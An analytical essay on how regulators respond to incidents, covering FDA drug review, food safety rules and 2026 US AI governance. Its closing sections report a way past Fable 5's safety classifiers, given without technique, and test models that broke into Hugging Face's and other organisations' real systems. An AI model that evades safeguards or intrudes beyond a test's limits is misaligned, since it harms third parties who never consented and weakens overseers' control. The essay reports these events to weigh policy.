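Carpenter and Chattopadhyay's team looked for a more direct effect of the deadlines. Using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008, they found that approvals had begun to bunch just before the deadline. The rate at which the FDA approved priority drugs in their sixth month of review was about 17 times as high as before the law, but in the eighth month it was only 1.5 times as high. (The article describes these figures as comparisons with a common baseline. Its "before" and "after" columns are exact reciprocals, however, so they must compare the same month in the two periods.)

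The team then followed 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. Drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later boxed warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The article describes these odds ratios as ratios of probabilities, which overstates the first result. If 10% of other drugs receive a boxed warning, odds 3.27 times as high mean that about 27% of the deadline drugs do, rather than 33%.

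KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals* describes a Yale study of 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010, of which 71 later had a withdrawal, a boxed warning or a safety announcement. These problems were more common among drugs approved near the deadline. Reviewers may have rushed, or they may have settled the easy cases early and left the doubtful ones until they had to decide. Problems were less common among drugs approved in under 200 days, possibly because their evidence was clearer. Carpenter and Chattopadhyay's team tried to account for this by comparing deadline drugs with drugs approved at the same stage before 1992, and deadline approval was still linked to later problems. But reviewers before 1992 had no deadline to leave their hardest cases for, so the comparison cannot rule out the second explanation.

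Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli dispute the finding in *Time Enough for Safety*. They report data errors and missing variables, and after correcting for these they find no robust or statistically significant link between deadlines and safety problems. Nardinelli worked for the FDA, which had an interest in the answer, but that is not a reason to dismiss mistakes in the data. The bunching of approvals is well established, but whether it causes harm remains in doubt.

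Carpenter prefers to speed up reviews without relying on deadlines. In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), Carpenter said that investors, financial analysts and patient groups start to weigh in as a deadline approaches, and argued that Congress should pay for more staff.

### Did the FDA become stricter after Vioxx?

In September 2004 Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx, which raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Companies had already pulled the painkiller Duract and the diabetes drug Rezulin because of possible liver damage, and the cholesterol drug Baycol because it could destroy muscle. The uproar over Vioxx was much larger. Plaintiffs' lawyers filed some 28,000 lawsuits against Merck, and critics accused the FDA of letting unsafe drugs reach the market.

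The figures for 2007 look like a reaction. The FDA approved only 19 new medicines, the fewest in 24 years. It issued about 75 new or revised boxed warnings, twice the number in 2004, and sent 40% more "approvable" letters, which typically postpone a decision until the company supplies more data. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, denied that the agency had become more conservative. Cayman Compass reported that she mostly blamed the industry's faltering research for the drop in approvals, and attributed the extra warnings to the agency relabelling a few large groups of drugs.

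The number of drug approvals doesn't show whether the FDA has become stricter, because it also falls when companies submit fewer drugs. The share of applications approved is more useful. According to the Associated Press' *FDA Delaying More New Drugs Over Safety*, it fell from 73% in the first seven and a half months of 2006 to 61% in the same period of 2007. Fewer submissions alone would not produce that drop, but worse submissions or chance could. If the FDA had decided about 60 applications in each period, a 12-point gap would not be unusual.

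The drugs the FDA held back are the clearest hint that its own judgement had changed. KFF Health News' *Experts Say FDA More Cautious in Approving New Drugs*, a 2006 summary of New York Times reporting, says that only one of 14 drugs submitted in fiscal year 2005 was approved on the first try, the lowest rate in at least ten years. But approvals of priority drugs had not slowed, so the agency was being harder on drugs that were not major advances on existing ones. Carpenter's model would predict this, because few patients complain when the fifth drug of its type is late. A regulator should also have learned this caution from Vioxx, since even a rare side effect can outweigh a small advantage over older painkillers.

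Drug companies pointed to Europe, where regulators had approved the diabetes drug Galvus, the painkiller Prexige and the weight-loss drug Acomplia while the FDA held them back. By the end of 2008, European regulators had turned against Prexige because of liver damage and Acomplia because of psychiatric side effects. Galvus stayed on sale, so the FDA's caution was right in two of the three cases.

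Lee Simon, a former FDA division head, said that reviewers worried "the decisions they make may come back to haunt them". Sidney Wolfe of the consumer group Public Citizen thought that companies without good drugs were using the agency as a scapegoat. Both may have been right. None of this evidence fully separates the effects of a stricter agency from those of a weaker industry. Separating them would require comparing the FDA's verdicts with another regulator's on the same applications, before and after 2004.

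Congress's response was more moderate than the uproar. In September 2007 it renewed the user fees and review deadlines, and in the same law it gave the FDA power to order safety studies and label changes after approval. These powers make an unsafe approval easier to find and correct, which reduces the harm it does without blocking more drugs. The following spring, the FDA began to follow the deadlines less strictly.

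### How much proof should a drug need?

Judging whether the FDA has been too strict requires some idea of the right approval threshold. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated it for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States.

In a standard trial, half the patients take the new drug and half take a placebo or an existing treatment. Researchers convert the difference between the groups into a score that measures its size relative to the variation expected by chance. By convention, the drug must score at least 1.96, and a drug that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of reaching that score.

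Montazerhodjat and Lo replace the convention with a version of the threshold formula for yes-or-no decisions. If half of all candidate drugs work, the best passing score is

*λ* = *d*/2 − (1/*d*) · ln(*c*₂/*c*₁)

As before, *d* is the gap between the two groups' scores, and here it grows with the number of patients. The harm per patient from rejecting a working drug is *c*₂, and the harm from approving a useless one with side effects is *c*₁. Montazerhodjat and Lo estimate both on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). For *c*₂ they add a disease's yearly deaths to the years people live with disability from it, weighted by severity, and divide the total by the number of people who have the disease or died of it. For *c*₁ they use the burden of medical side effects in general, 0.07.

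Pancreatic cancer has a severity of 0.71, so ln(0.71/0.07) is about 2.3. The best trial has 1,027 patients in each group, which makes *d* about 2.8. The passing score is then roughly 1.4 − 0.8 = 0.6, and about 28% of useless drugs would pass. The calculation includes the number of patients because a larger trial is better at distinguishing working drugs from useless ones but delays a working drug for everyone else.

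| Disease | Severity | Best limit on useless drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The best limit is looser than 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases and stricter for five. The published version of *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) puts the best limit at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

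If 100 working and 100 useless drugs for pancreatic cancer were each tested in a trial with 1,027 patients per group, the usual limit would reject 19 of the working drugs and approve two or three of the useless ones. The looser limit would reject one working drug and approve 28 useless ones. Based on the paper's estimates of the harm from each kind of error, the usual limit would do nearly five times as much harm as the looser one.

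This result depends heavily on the assumption that the harm of rejecting a working drug, *c*₂, equals the whole burden of the disease, as if the drug would have cured everyone. But the trials are designed to detect quite a small improvement, and most new cancer drugs prolong life rather than cure the disease. If a working drug removed only a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, *c*₂ would be about the same as *c*₁, and the formula would put the best limit at about 3.6%, close to the one the FDA already uses.

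The best limit also depends on the share of drugs that work. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that if 60% of pancreatic cancer drugs worked instead of 50%, the best limit would rise from 27.9% to 51.2%. Companies would respond to a looser limit by submitting weaker drugs, which would lower that share and therefore the best limit.

Even if the analysis is correct, it is poor evidence that the FDA fears blame. An agency that feared blame would be too strict for every disease, but the 2.5% limit is too loose for diabetes and prostate cancer. A single convention applied to very different diseases explains this better. The FDA can also depart from the convention, as it did for eteplirsen.

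Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that a board of patient representatives could advise the FDA on how serious each kind of error is. Patients would then have a say in the approval threshold before anyone knew which drug it would affect, so a crowd at a hearing would have less reason to demand an exception.

### Reversals in 2026

The FDA's latest changes followed a change of leadership rather than a disaster. Liu (2026) reports in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the agency has quietly shelved a very fast review program that its former head, Marty Makary, had launched. A month earlier, the FDA had agreed to reconsider Vyglxia, a rare disease drug that the previous leadership had rejected. Alvarado (2026) describes it in *Biohaven's previously rejected rare disease drug to get fresh FDA review* as another such drug whose rejection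 might be reversed.

This is not clearly a loosening or a tightening. The old leadership was quick with some drugs and strict with others, and the new one is reversing both policies. A new review also doesn't guarantee approval, and the company may have submitted better evidence. *FDA 'reset' continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* (Jensen, 2026) quotes an analyst who thought a new framework for rare disease drugs might leave investors with less of a "guessing game".

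Outsiders may find it harder to judge such reversals in future because the FDA appears to have stopped publishing the letters in which it tells companies why it has not approved a drug. Without them, it is difficult to know whether a company submitted new data or the agency lowered its standard.

The agency also lacks settled leadership and has lost experienced staff. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported in November 2026 that the Trump administration had withdrawn its nominee for commissioner at the last minute. In an essay for Asterisk, a former employee of the FDA's drug centre described many colleagues who had resigned or lost their jobs. If the 2003 estimate still holds, losing 100 staff would add about three months to a review. Companies could easily mistake the delay for new caution, even if the agency had not changed its threshold.

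## Food safety rules after outbreaks

Companies can sell food without the prior approval that the FDA requires for drugs. Officials write rules, inspect plants and step in when people fall ill. A permissive error usually means failing to act against a dangerous plant, and a restrictive error means closing a plant or banning a food that did more good than harm. Health agencies have counted infections and tested food for decades, so it is sometimes possible to check whether a rule written after an outbreak made food safer.

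Two American agencies handle most food safety regulation. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, inspects meat and poultry. The FDA covers roughly 80% of the food supply, including lettuce and infant formula.

### Hamburgers and hazard plans

In the winter of 1992–93, undercooked hamburgers from the fast-food chain Jack in the Box infected more than 700 people in the western United States with *E. coli* O157:H7, a strain that can cause kidney failure in children. Four children died. Federal inspectors examined carcasses by sight, touch and smell, which cannot detect the bacterium.

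In 1994 the US Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) declared that ground beef containing the E. coli strain O157:H7 was adulterated, which made it illegal to sell, and started testing for it. Industry groups sued and lost. In July 1996 the agency issued a much broader rule that required every meat and poultry plant to write a hazard-control plan. In the plan, the plant lists what could contaminate its products and picks the steps where it can stop each hazard. For each step it sets a measurable limit, such as the temperature of a hot-water carcass wash, and records whether it met the limit. Demeritt, Rothstein and colleagues (2015), in *Mobilizing risk*, trace the method to NASA, which developed it to prevent food poisoning from astronauts' ready meals. Large plants had to comply by January 1998 and the smallest by January 2000. The rule also capped the share of samples that could contain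 salmonella, so that inspectors had some evidence of whether a plan worked.

Nobody had tested ground beef systematically for the strain before 1993, so there is no true before-and-after comparison. FSIS found it in 0.86% of samples in 2000 and 0.78% in 2002, then in 0.30% in 2003 and 0.17% in 2004. The sharp fall came years after the 1996 rule but right after a second alarm in 2002, when the meat company ConAgra recalled about 19 million pounds of beef and FSIS told beef plants to reassess their plans with this bacterium in mind. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported that the rate of human infections in 2004 was 42% below its 1996–98 level. Restaurants had also begun to cook hamburgers more thoroughly, so the plans were probably not the only cause.

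Salmonella contamination of chicken fell, rose and fell again. FSIS found salmonella on about 20% of chicken carcasses before the rule, and on about 11% in the first large plants to adopt the plans it required. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could not close a beef plant merely for failing its salmonella tests. By 2005 the share of contaminated chicken carcasses had risen to about 16%. FSIS then announced that it would publish how individual plants performed, and by 2009 the share was about 7%. Because the written rule hardly changed in these years, the swings may reflect changes in the consequences of failing a test. The timing fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because chicken companies were also changing their equipment and chemicals. Illness fell less than contamination, with salmonella infections from all sources only about 8% lower in 2004 than in 1996–98.

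### BSE and the Food Standards Agency

BSE spread among British cattle through feed that contained the remains of other cattle. In March 1996 ministers acknowledged that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. They soon banned meat from cattle older than thirty months, the animals most likely to be infectious. Tony Blair's government then took food safety policy away from the farm ministry, which had been responsible for promoting the food industry as well as protecting consumers. The new Food Standards Agency (FSA) opened in 2000.

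Confirmed cases in cattle fell from a peak of about 37,000 in 1992 to about 1,400 by 2000, mainly because of a 1988 ban on the contaminated feed and not because of the new agency. Cattle take about five years to show symptoms, so cases kept rising for four years after the ban. A minister who judged the ban by the 1991 figures would have concluded that it had failed and might have added much harsher measures, the kind of mistake that delayed information makes likely.

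In 2005 the FSA relaxed the thirty-month ban after an extensive consultation. Demeritt and colleagues describe the ban as having brought a very small gain in safety at great cost. It may still have been justified in 1996, when more cattle carried BSE and nobody knew how many people would die. But its value shrank every year, and nine years was a long time to keep it.

The FSA also endorsed risk-based inspection, which means visiting premises more often if they are more likely to cause harm or could cause worse harm. Council inspectors had begun to score food businesses this way in the late 1980s, borrowing the system from their workplace inspections, and the health department had put it into national guidance by 1996, so it was not a loosening after the crisis. In slaughterhouses, however, inspectors still examined every carcass against a checklist about half a century old, although many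 of the diseases on it had become rare. European law required these checks, and vets defended them. The checks had outlived much of their purpose, which is consistent with a regulatory ratchet, though no single scandal had produced them.

A later scandal did bring a response out of proportion to the danger. In 2013, after tests found horse meat in products sold as beef, the environment minister, previously a strong supporter of deregulation, pressed the FSA to have companies test all their processed beef. Horse meat is not generally dangerous, so the discovery was evidence of fraud much more than of a health risk. Fraud justified testing some suppliers, but testing every product regardless of risk looks more like a reaction to the headlines.

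### Infant formula: too slow, then too sudden

*Cronobacter* is a bacterium that rarely infects people but can kill newborns. In February 2021 a whistleblower sent a warning about a factory in Sturgis, Michigan, where Abbott Nutrition made powdered infant formula. According to CBS News' *FDA "inadvertently archived" complaint about Abbott infant formula plant, audit says*, an FDA employee filed the email away by mistake, and it resurfaced only when a reporter asked for it in June 2022.

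A second whistleblower complaint arrived in October 2021. *The Food and Drug Administration's Inspection and Recall Process Should Be Improved*, an audit by the HHS Office of Inspector General, found that the FDA's senior leaders did not learn of the complaint for nearly four months and that the agency took 102 days to start an inspection. During those 102 days, two more complaints reported one illness and one death among infants who had consumed the plant's formula, though the formula samples tested negative.

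Inspectors found five strains of *Cronobacter* and poor safety practices in Abbott's factory, Food Safety Magazine reported. On 17 February 2022 the FDA warned consumers, and Abbott recalled several products and stopped production. The pandemic had already tightened formula supplies. Some parents drove from state to state looking for formula, according to Food Safety News' *IG report helps tell why the infant formula shortage ever happened* (2024).

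In mid-May, three months after the recall, the FDA began to let foreign companies sell formula that did not meet every American requirement, if the agency was satisfied it was safe. The government flew some of it in on military aircraft. In the threshold model, loosening the rules was correct, because blocking a safe product does far more harm when the shelves are empty. The change also suggests that some of the import requirements had added little safety before the shortage.

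Leaving the factory alone for so long was a permissive error by the FDA. The restrictive error is harder to identify. Abbott stopped production voluntarily, and the FDA considered this necessary. CDC scientists had bacteria from only two of the sick infants, and neither sample matched the strains in the factory, so nobody knows whether its formula infected any of them. But even if closing a dirty factory was right, closing it with no replacement ready did great harm that the government could have reduced. The FDA's own review (2022) noted that officials usually decide food safety cases without regard to supply, and that neither the FDA nor any other federal agency had the powers or expertise to manage a shortage. An inspection in the autumn of 2021 might have left time to repair the factory while other companies built up stock.

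Both errors therefore came partly from the same delay, which can be explained without fear of blame. The FDA's review describes an undelivered letter, samples held up in transit, computer systems that did not share data, and COVID-19 cases at the factory that kept inspectors away. It found no single action that explained the events. The reviewers interviewed 61 employees, who had an obvious interest in blaming systems, but the later audit was independent of the FDA and also found mostly missing procedures.

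Since then, the FDA has set up a group of inspectors who work only on formula and other critical foods, an agency spokesperson told Fortune (2024). The audit made nine recommendations. By April 2026 the FDA had carried out seven and satisfied the auditors with an alternative to an eighth. The remaining one concerned procedures for ordering a formula recall, the most drastic step available. Finishing these procedures doesn't show whether formula factories are cleaner.

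### A limit on salmonella that never took effect

In August 2024 FSIS proposed to do for poultry roughly what it had done for hamburgers thirty years earlier. The proposal would have treated raw chicken and some turkey products as adulterated if they contained certain levels and types of salmonella. CIDRAP's *USDA withdraws proposal to reduce Salmonella in poultry* gives the level as 10 colony-forming units (a measure of live bacteria) per gram. Plants would also have had to test carcasses at two points on the line and send the results to the agency.

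FSIS withdrew the plan in April 2025, under a new administration. The Federal Register notice (2025) says that the 7,089 comments, only 1,415 of them unique letters, raised issues needing further study, including the agency's legal authority and the burden on small processors. These issues are serious, since FSIS had lost in court over salmonella before. Lobbying is another possible reason. Food Safety Magazine's *USDA Withdraws Proposed Regulatory Framework for Salmonella in Poultry* (2025) reports that the National Chicken Council called the plan unnecessary and supported a bill to cut off its funding.

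A voluntary scheme has taken its place for now. The Poultry Site's *USDA launches Salmonella pilot project for raw poultry plants* (2026) explains that plants can measure salmonella throughout their production lines or add steps to their hazard-control plans to reduce it. Plants can also ask for permission to sample less often than the rules require. Sampling less often need not make chicken more dangerous, because measuring salmonella levels at many points can reveal more than routine samples at two. But plants that expect bad results have little reason to volunteer.

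FSIS has been tightening its checks on another bacterium, *Listeria*, at the same time. Beach (2026) reports in *USDA to expand testing at deli counters* that the new tests are among several changes made after a 2024 outbreak that investigators traced to Boar's Head deli meat. The outbreak made 61 people ill and killed ten. When FSIS proposed the poultry rule, it estimated that salmonella in chicken made about 125,000 Americans ill every year. Those cases are mostly scattered and milder, and few victims can name the company responsible. An agency that responds to blame would act on the deli meat first, but so would one that cared about deaths and thought *Listeria* easier to control, since cooked meat should contain none of it and raw chicken often contains salmonella when it arrives.

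### Tracing lettuce

When people in several states catch the same infection, investigators have to trace what they ate back to its source. Under the older American rules, many food companies only had to record who supplied them and whom they supplied. Farms and restaurants were exempt even from this, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration's Food Traceability Rule*. In a 2011 law, Congress told the FDA to require better records for high-risk foods. The FDA finished the rule in 2022, and only because campaigners had sued and a court had set deadlines. Under the rule, the company that first packs a batch gives it a code, and every later business must keep the code with the food. Investigators can then follow a batch directly instead of reconstructing each sale.

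This could reduce both kinds of error, much as a better test does in the threshold model. Investigators could find contaminated lettuce sooner while condemning less of the safe lettuce. In 2018, the authorities told people to avoid romaine from an entire growing region because they couldn't narrow down the source.

Companies were supposed to comply by 20 January 2026. In August 2025 the FDA proposed a 30-month delay, citing concerns about how much time businesses needed, and Congress then barred it from enforcing the rule before 20 July 2028. The industry's difficulty is plausible, because if one supplier fails to pass on the code, the companies after it can't trace the food back to its source. Agri-Pulse's *FDA delays food traceability compliance date* called the delay a win for some food industry groups.

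Then the country had its largest recorded outbreak of cyclosporiasis, a diarrhoeal illness caused by a parasite. ABC News' *Parasitic outbreak linked to iceberg lettuce is over* (2026) gives a total of 12,883 cases in 21 states. The worst previous year had about 4,700 reported cases nationwide. Two people died in the 2026 outbreak. ABC7 Los Angeles' *US officials declare an end to record-setting cyclospora outbreak* (2026) reported that investigators linked it to lettuce from the producer Taylor Farms, but officials still did not know how the parasite had got into the food when they declared the outbreak over in September.

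This outbreak has not revived the traceability requirement, as it should have if prominent incidents reliably led to stricter rules. Consumer groups asked congressional leaders to end the delay (Beach, 2026, *Coalition wants Congress to rescind delay of food traceability rule*). In October, however, the FDA was preparing to discuss guidance that would reduce some companies' duties under the rule (Beach, 2026, *FDA meeting seeks to gather input on exemptions from Food Traceability Rule*). The law that delays enforcement also directs the FDA to find more flexibility in how businesses track batches. Marler (2026), in *The Traceability Rule dies or lives on Dec. 11*, warned that Congress could repeat this instruction in the funding bill due by December 11. Marler is a lawyer for many of the outbreak's victims and has a stake in better records, but is right that batch codes help most in speeding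 up an investigation.

Fear of blame may explain part of this. The public blamed a lettuce company and a restaurant chain, while few people had heard of the rule or knew that Congress had delayed it. The rule would also have made it easier to see which companies had handled the bad lettuce, which gives those companies a reason to prefer vague records.

### Who answers for a failure

Demeritt and colleagues compared food and workplace safety regulation in Britain, using documents and about twenty interviews with regulators. Both systems inspect huge numbers of businesses, often with the same council staff, but their legal aims differ.

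| | Workplace safety | Food safety |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Reduce risk as far as is "reasonably practicable" | Sell no food that injures health, whatever prevention costs |
| Who makes policy | The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) | The FSA, within what was then EU law |
| Who inspects | HSE and local councils | Local councils, with the FSA in slaughterhouses |
| Likely defence after a disaster | No regulator can remove every risk | The seller or the council failed in its duty |

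Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) both writes and enforces rules, so it cannot easily blame another public body. This gives it more reason than the Food Standards Agency (FSA) to say openly that some accidents will happen. After 23 cockle-pickers drowned in Morecambe Bay in 2004, HSE revised its guidance and stepped up enforcement, but its spokesman also said that nobody could eliminate risk. The FSA mostly sets policy that councils carry out. When food makes people ill, it can blame the council or the seller, who had promised safe food. Demeritt and colleagues think this leaves the FSA under less pressure to state how much risk it accepts.

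Comparing two systems in one country cannot show that divided responsibility caused the difference. Consumers also expect safe food more firmly than the public expects risk-free building sites, and that alone might explain why no minister has proposed an acceptable number of poisonings. Still, an agency that can pass on the blame for an unworkable rule has little reason to fix it, and council officers told the researchers that they sometimes ignored the FSA's guidance because they found it impractical.

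Written procedures can protect food inspectors from blame, as checklists protected Britain's probation officers. Scoring businesses by risk helps council inspectors reach the worst kitchens first, and it lets them explain why they had not visited a restaurant where someone later fell ill. The scores serve consumers as long as they predict danger, but they can also be used to justify inspecting less. *Regulatory inspection and the changing legitimacy of health and safety* describes a dramatic fall in British workplace inspections as the meaning of "risk-based regulation" changed.

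Hazard-control plans can also protect companies and inspectors from blame. In Britain, a company that sells unsafe food can escape conviction by proving that it made every reasonable check, so its records are also its legal defence. An inspector can meet the formal requirements of the job by reading those records and noting the faults. At the Boar's Head plant in Virginia, inspectors wrote 69 reports of violations in the year before the outbreak was over. State employees did the inspections on behalf of FSIS, so responsibility was also divided. The reports later showed that officials had known about the dirt, but the reports had not been enough to stop it while the plant was running.

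### Why some reforms lasted

The ban on the dangerous *E. coli* strain in ground beef has survived for more than thirty years, under presidents of both parties, and in 2011 FSIS extended it to six more strains. Judging by the test results, this looks like a lasting correction. The courts upheld the ban, and big restaurant chains began to demand tests from their suppliers, so untested beef would have been hard to sell to large buyers. Regular testing also helped, because officials could detect renewed contamination without waiting for another child to die.

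In Britain, Demeritt and colleagues found that the strict food law had support from businesses that might be expected to oppose it. Supermarkets did not want to fight consumer groups over how much food poisoning was acceptable, and large manufacturers could bear the cost of strict rules more easily than smaller rivals. Changing the law would also have required agreement at several points in London and Brussels. Coffee gives a similar explanation for Europe's slower retreat from its bank rules. Rules that stay strict because they suit large companies are not necessarily set at the right level.

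The two recent American rules fell or stalled before companies had to follow them. At that stage, an industry knows what a rule will cost, but plants have not built it into their routines and officials cannot point to illnesses it prevented. The salmonella limit also lacked backing from large buyers like those that had made untested hamburger meat hard to sell.

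## How governments have responded to AI incidents

AI regulators have no equivalent of the infection counts that food regulators can compare before and after a rule changes, so the main evidence about their behaviour is what they did, when, and the reasons they gave.

In an early example, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in late March 2023, less than two weeks after a fault in its chatbot, ChatGPT, had shown some users other people's chat titles and payment details. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding privacy notices and an age check. ChatGPT had lacked an age check since its launch, so the fault probably prompted the order but was not the only reason for it.

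### From hands-off to a voluntary review

On the first day of his second term, in January 2025, Donald Trump rescinded Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. This ended a scheme for the Commerce Department to collect the results of companies' own safety tests, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes. Trump also tried to stop the states from regulating AI. After the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to strip a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, he signed an order in December telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. States kept regulating AI, and in July 2026 Illinois became the first to require outside audits of AI models, according to *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (Bailey, 2026).

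The administration's attitude changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company at first gave it only to selected partners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took charge of the response, largely because attackers could use such a model against banks. Officials drafted an order inviting companies to show the government new models up to 90 days before release.

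Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, report that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, had phoned that morning to warn that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing requirement. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought that dropping the plan would make heavy-handed rules more likely, because without a settled process the White House would have to improvise under pressure when a threat arrived, and its regulation would be "indiscriminate and panicked". They published this on 26 May, seventeen days before the export controls.

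In the Washington Examiner article *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026), Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the new interest in regulation "a textbook overcorrection", arguing that the technology had merely improved. But wrongly permitting a model does more harm if the model can find flaws in banking software, so a regulator that learns from evidence should lower its threshold for intervening somewhat. In May, the government had no method for deciding how far to lower it.

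On 2 June Trump signed a version of the executive order with a shorter window of up to 30 days. It gave agencies up to 60 days to decide which models were powerful enough to count and to design the voluntary scheme (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*). The order also ruled out any mandatory licence. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, when the agencies still had more than seven weeks to finish this work.

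### Eighteen days in June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of the same model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with safety classifiers meant to stop people from using it for hacking, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of vetted partners.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and told the company. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding on 11 June during a White House call about something else. Officials suggested he tell Bessent, and he did the same day. The next afternoon Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic the letter imposing export controls.

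The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic, also quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. A source close to the company said the government had known about the release date and had not objected.

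They also disagree about how serious the bypass was. Sacks said that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had turned up a few minor flaws that people already knew about, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic later tested the one case in which Fable 5 had produced a working demonstration of an attack. All eight other models named in its results could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5.

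Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outside experts mostly took its side. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report after receiving it from Anthropic, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending a network ask. More than 80 security executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting the company, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Many of them presumably wanted to use such models for defence, so they had their own reasons to sign.

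Lutnick gave a different reason in the letter, writing that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models. But the rule he cited concerns military intelligence users from a short list of countries, while the order shut out all foreign nationals, as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes. The essay also doubts that sending questions to a model over the internet counts as exporting it, since the user never receives the model. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the law did not already cover it. Rozenshtein found the legal basis at least plausible on its face. He later took a post at Anthropic, according to Lawfare, but this view favoured the government. One company sued on 23 June, and the government withdrew the controls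 a week later, probably before any court could settle the question.

US officials lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 but did not mention Fable 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Restoring the version with fewer safeguards first made sense if officials feared that the wrong people would get access, because they had approved each user, but it was odd if they mainly feared the bypass.

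Lutnick withdrew the remaining export restrictions on 30 June. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier to block Amazon's technique and had promised the government earlier access to future models. So officials had some new grounds for a different decision, but they did not publish the evaluation, which would show how much the risk had changed.

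### A launch that nobody approved

OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went through a gentler version of the same process. On 26 June the company released it to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company did this at the government's request, and that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports roughly 20 partners and calls the release the first American launch of a leading model with a government-managed access list.

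OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July, after government tests and meetings. When news broke that officials had approved the release, a White House official objected in a statement quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that the company decides when to release a model.

The statement was consistent with the June order, which had ruled out licences. It would also help officials avoid blame. If an attacker used Sol to shut down a hospital, officials could say they had never approved the model, and if customers complained about the delay, officials could say OpenAI had chosen it. Hood calls this kind of blame avoidance an agency strategy.

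Later in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, described the arrangement differently. He told a House hearing that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route (S&P Global, 2026). A company that hears both statements has good reason to treat the review as compulsory, but it has no formal decision to appeal. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, called this an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules.

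### The Hugging Face break-in

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that during an internal security test, Sol and a stronger, unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a site where developers share AI models. Nobody had intended the break-in. Hugging Face contained it, and its early investigation found unauthorised access to some internal data and credentials but no changes to its public models. OpenAI later added that its models had also compromised accounts on other companies' services.

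Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that three of its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's newsletter, *AI Briefing* (2026).

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. According to TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* (2026), the bill would first cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI and have built a system with more than $100 million worth of computing power. These companies would have to report incidents and be able to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. In an emergency, the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. A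 company that ignored such an order could face a penalty of $20 million a day.

However, the bill generally excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. The break-in that prompted it happened during a structured test, so the government might have had no power to order a shutdown. Similarly, thalidomide led Congress to require proof that drugs work, a rule that would not have kept thalidomide off the market. The exclusion may be sensible, because testers must push models towards dangerous behaviour, and companies might test less if every alarming result could bring an emergency order. But that reasoning does not apply once a model leaves the test and enters another company's network, because the people at risk there have not agreed to take part.

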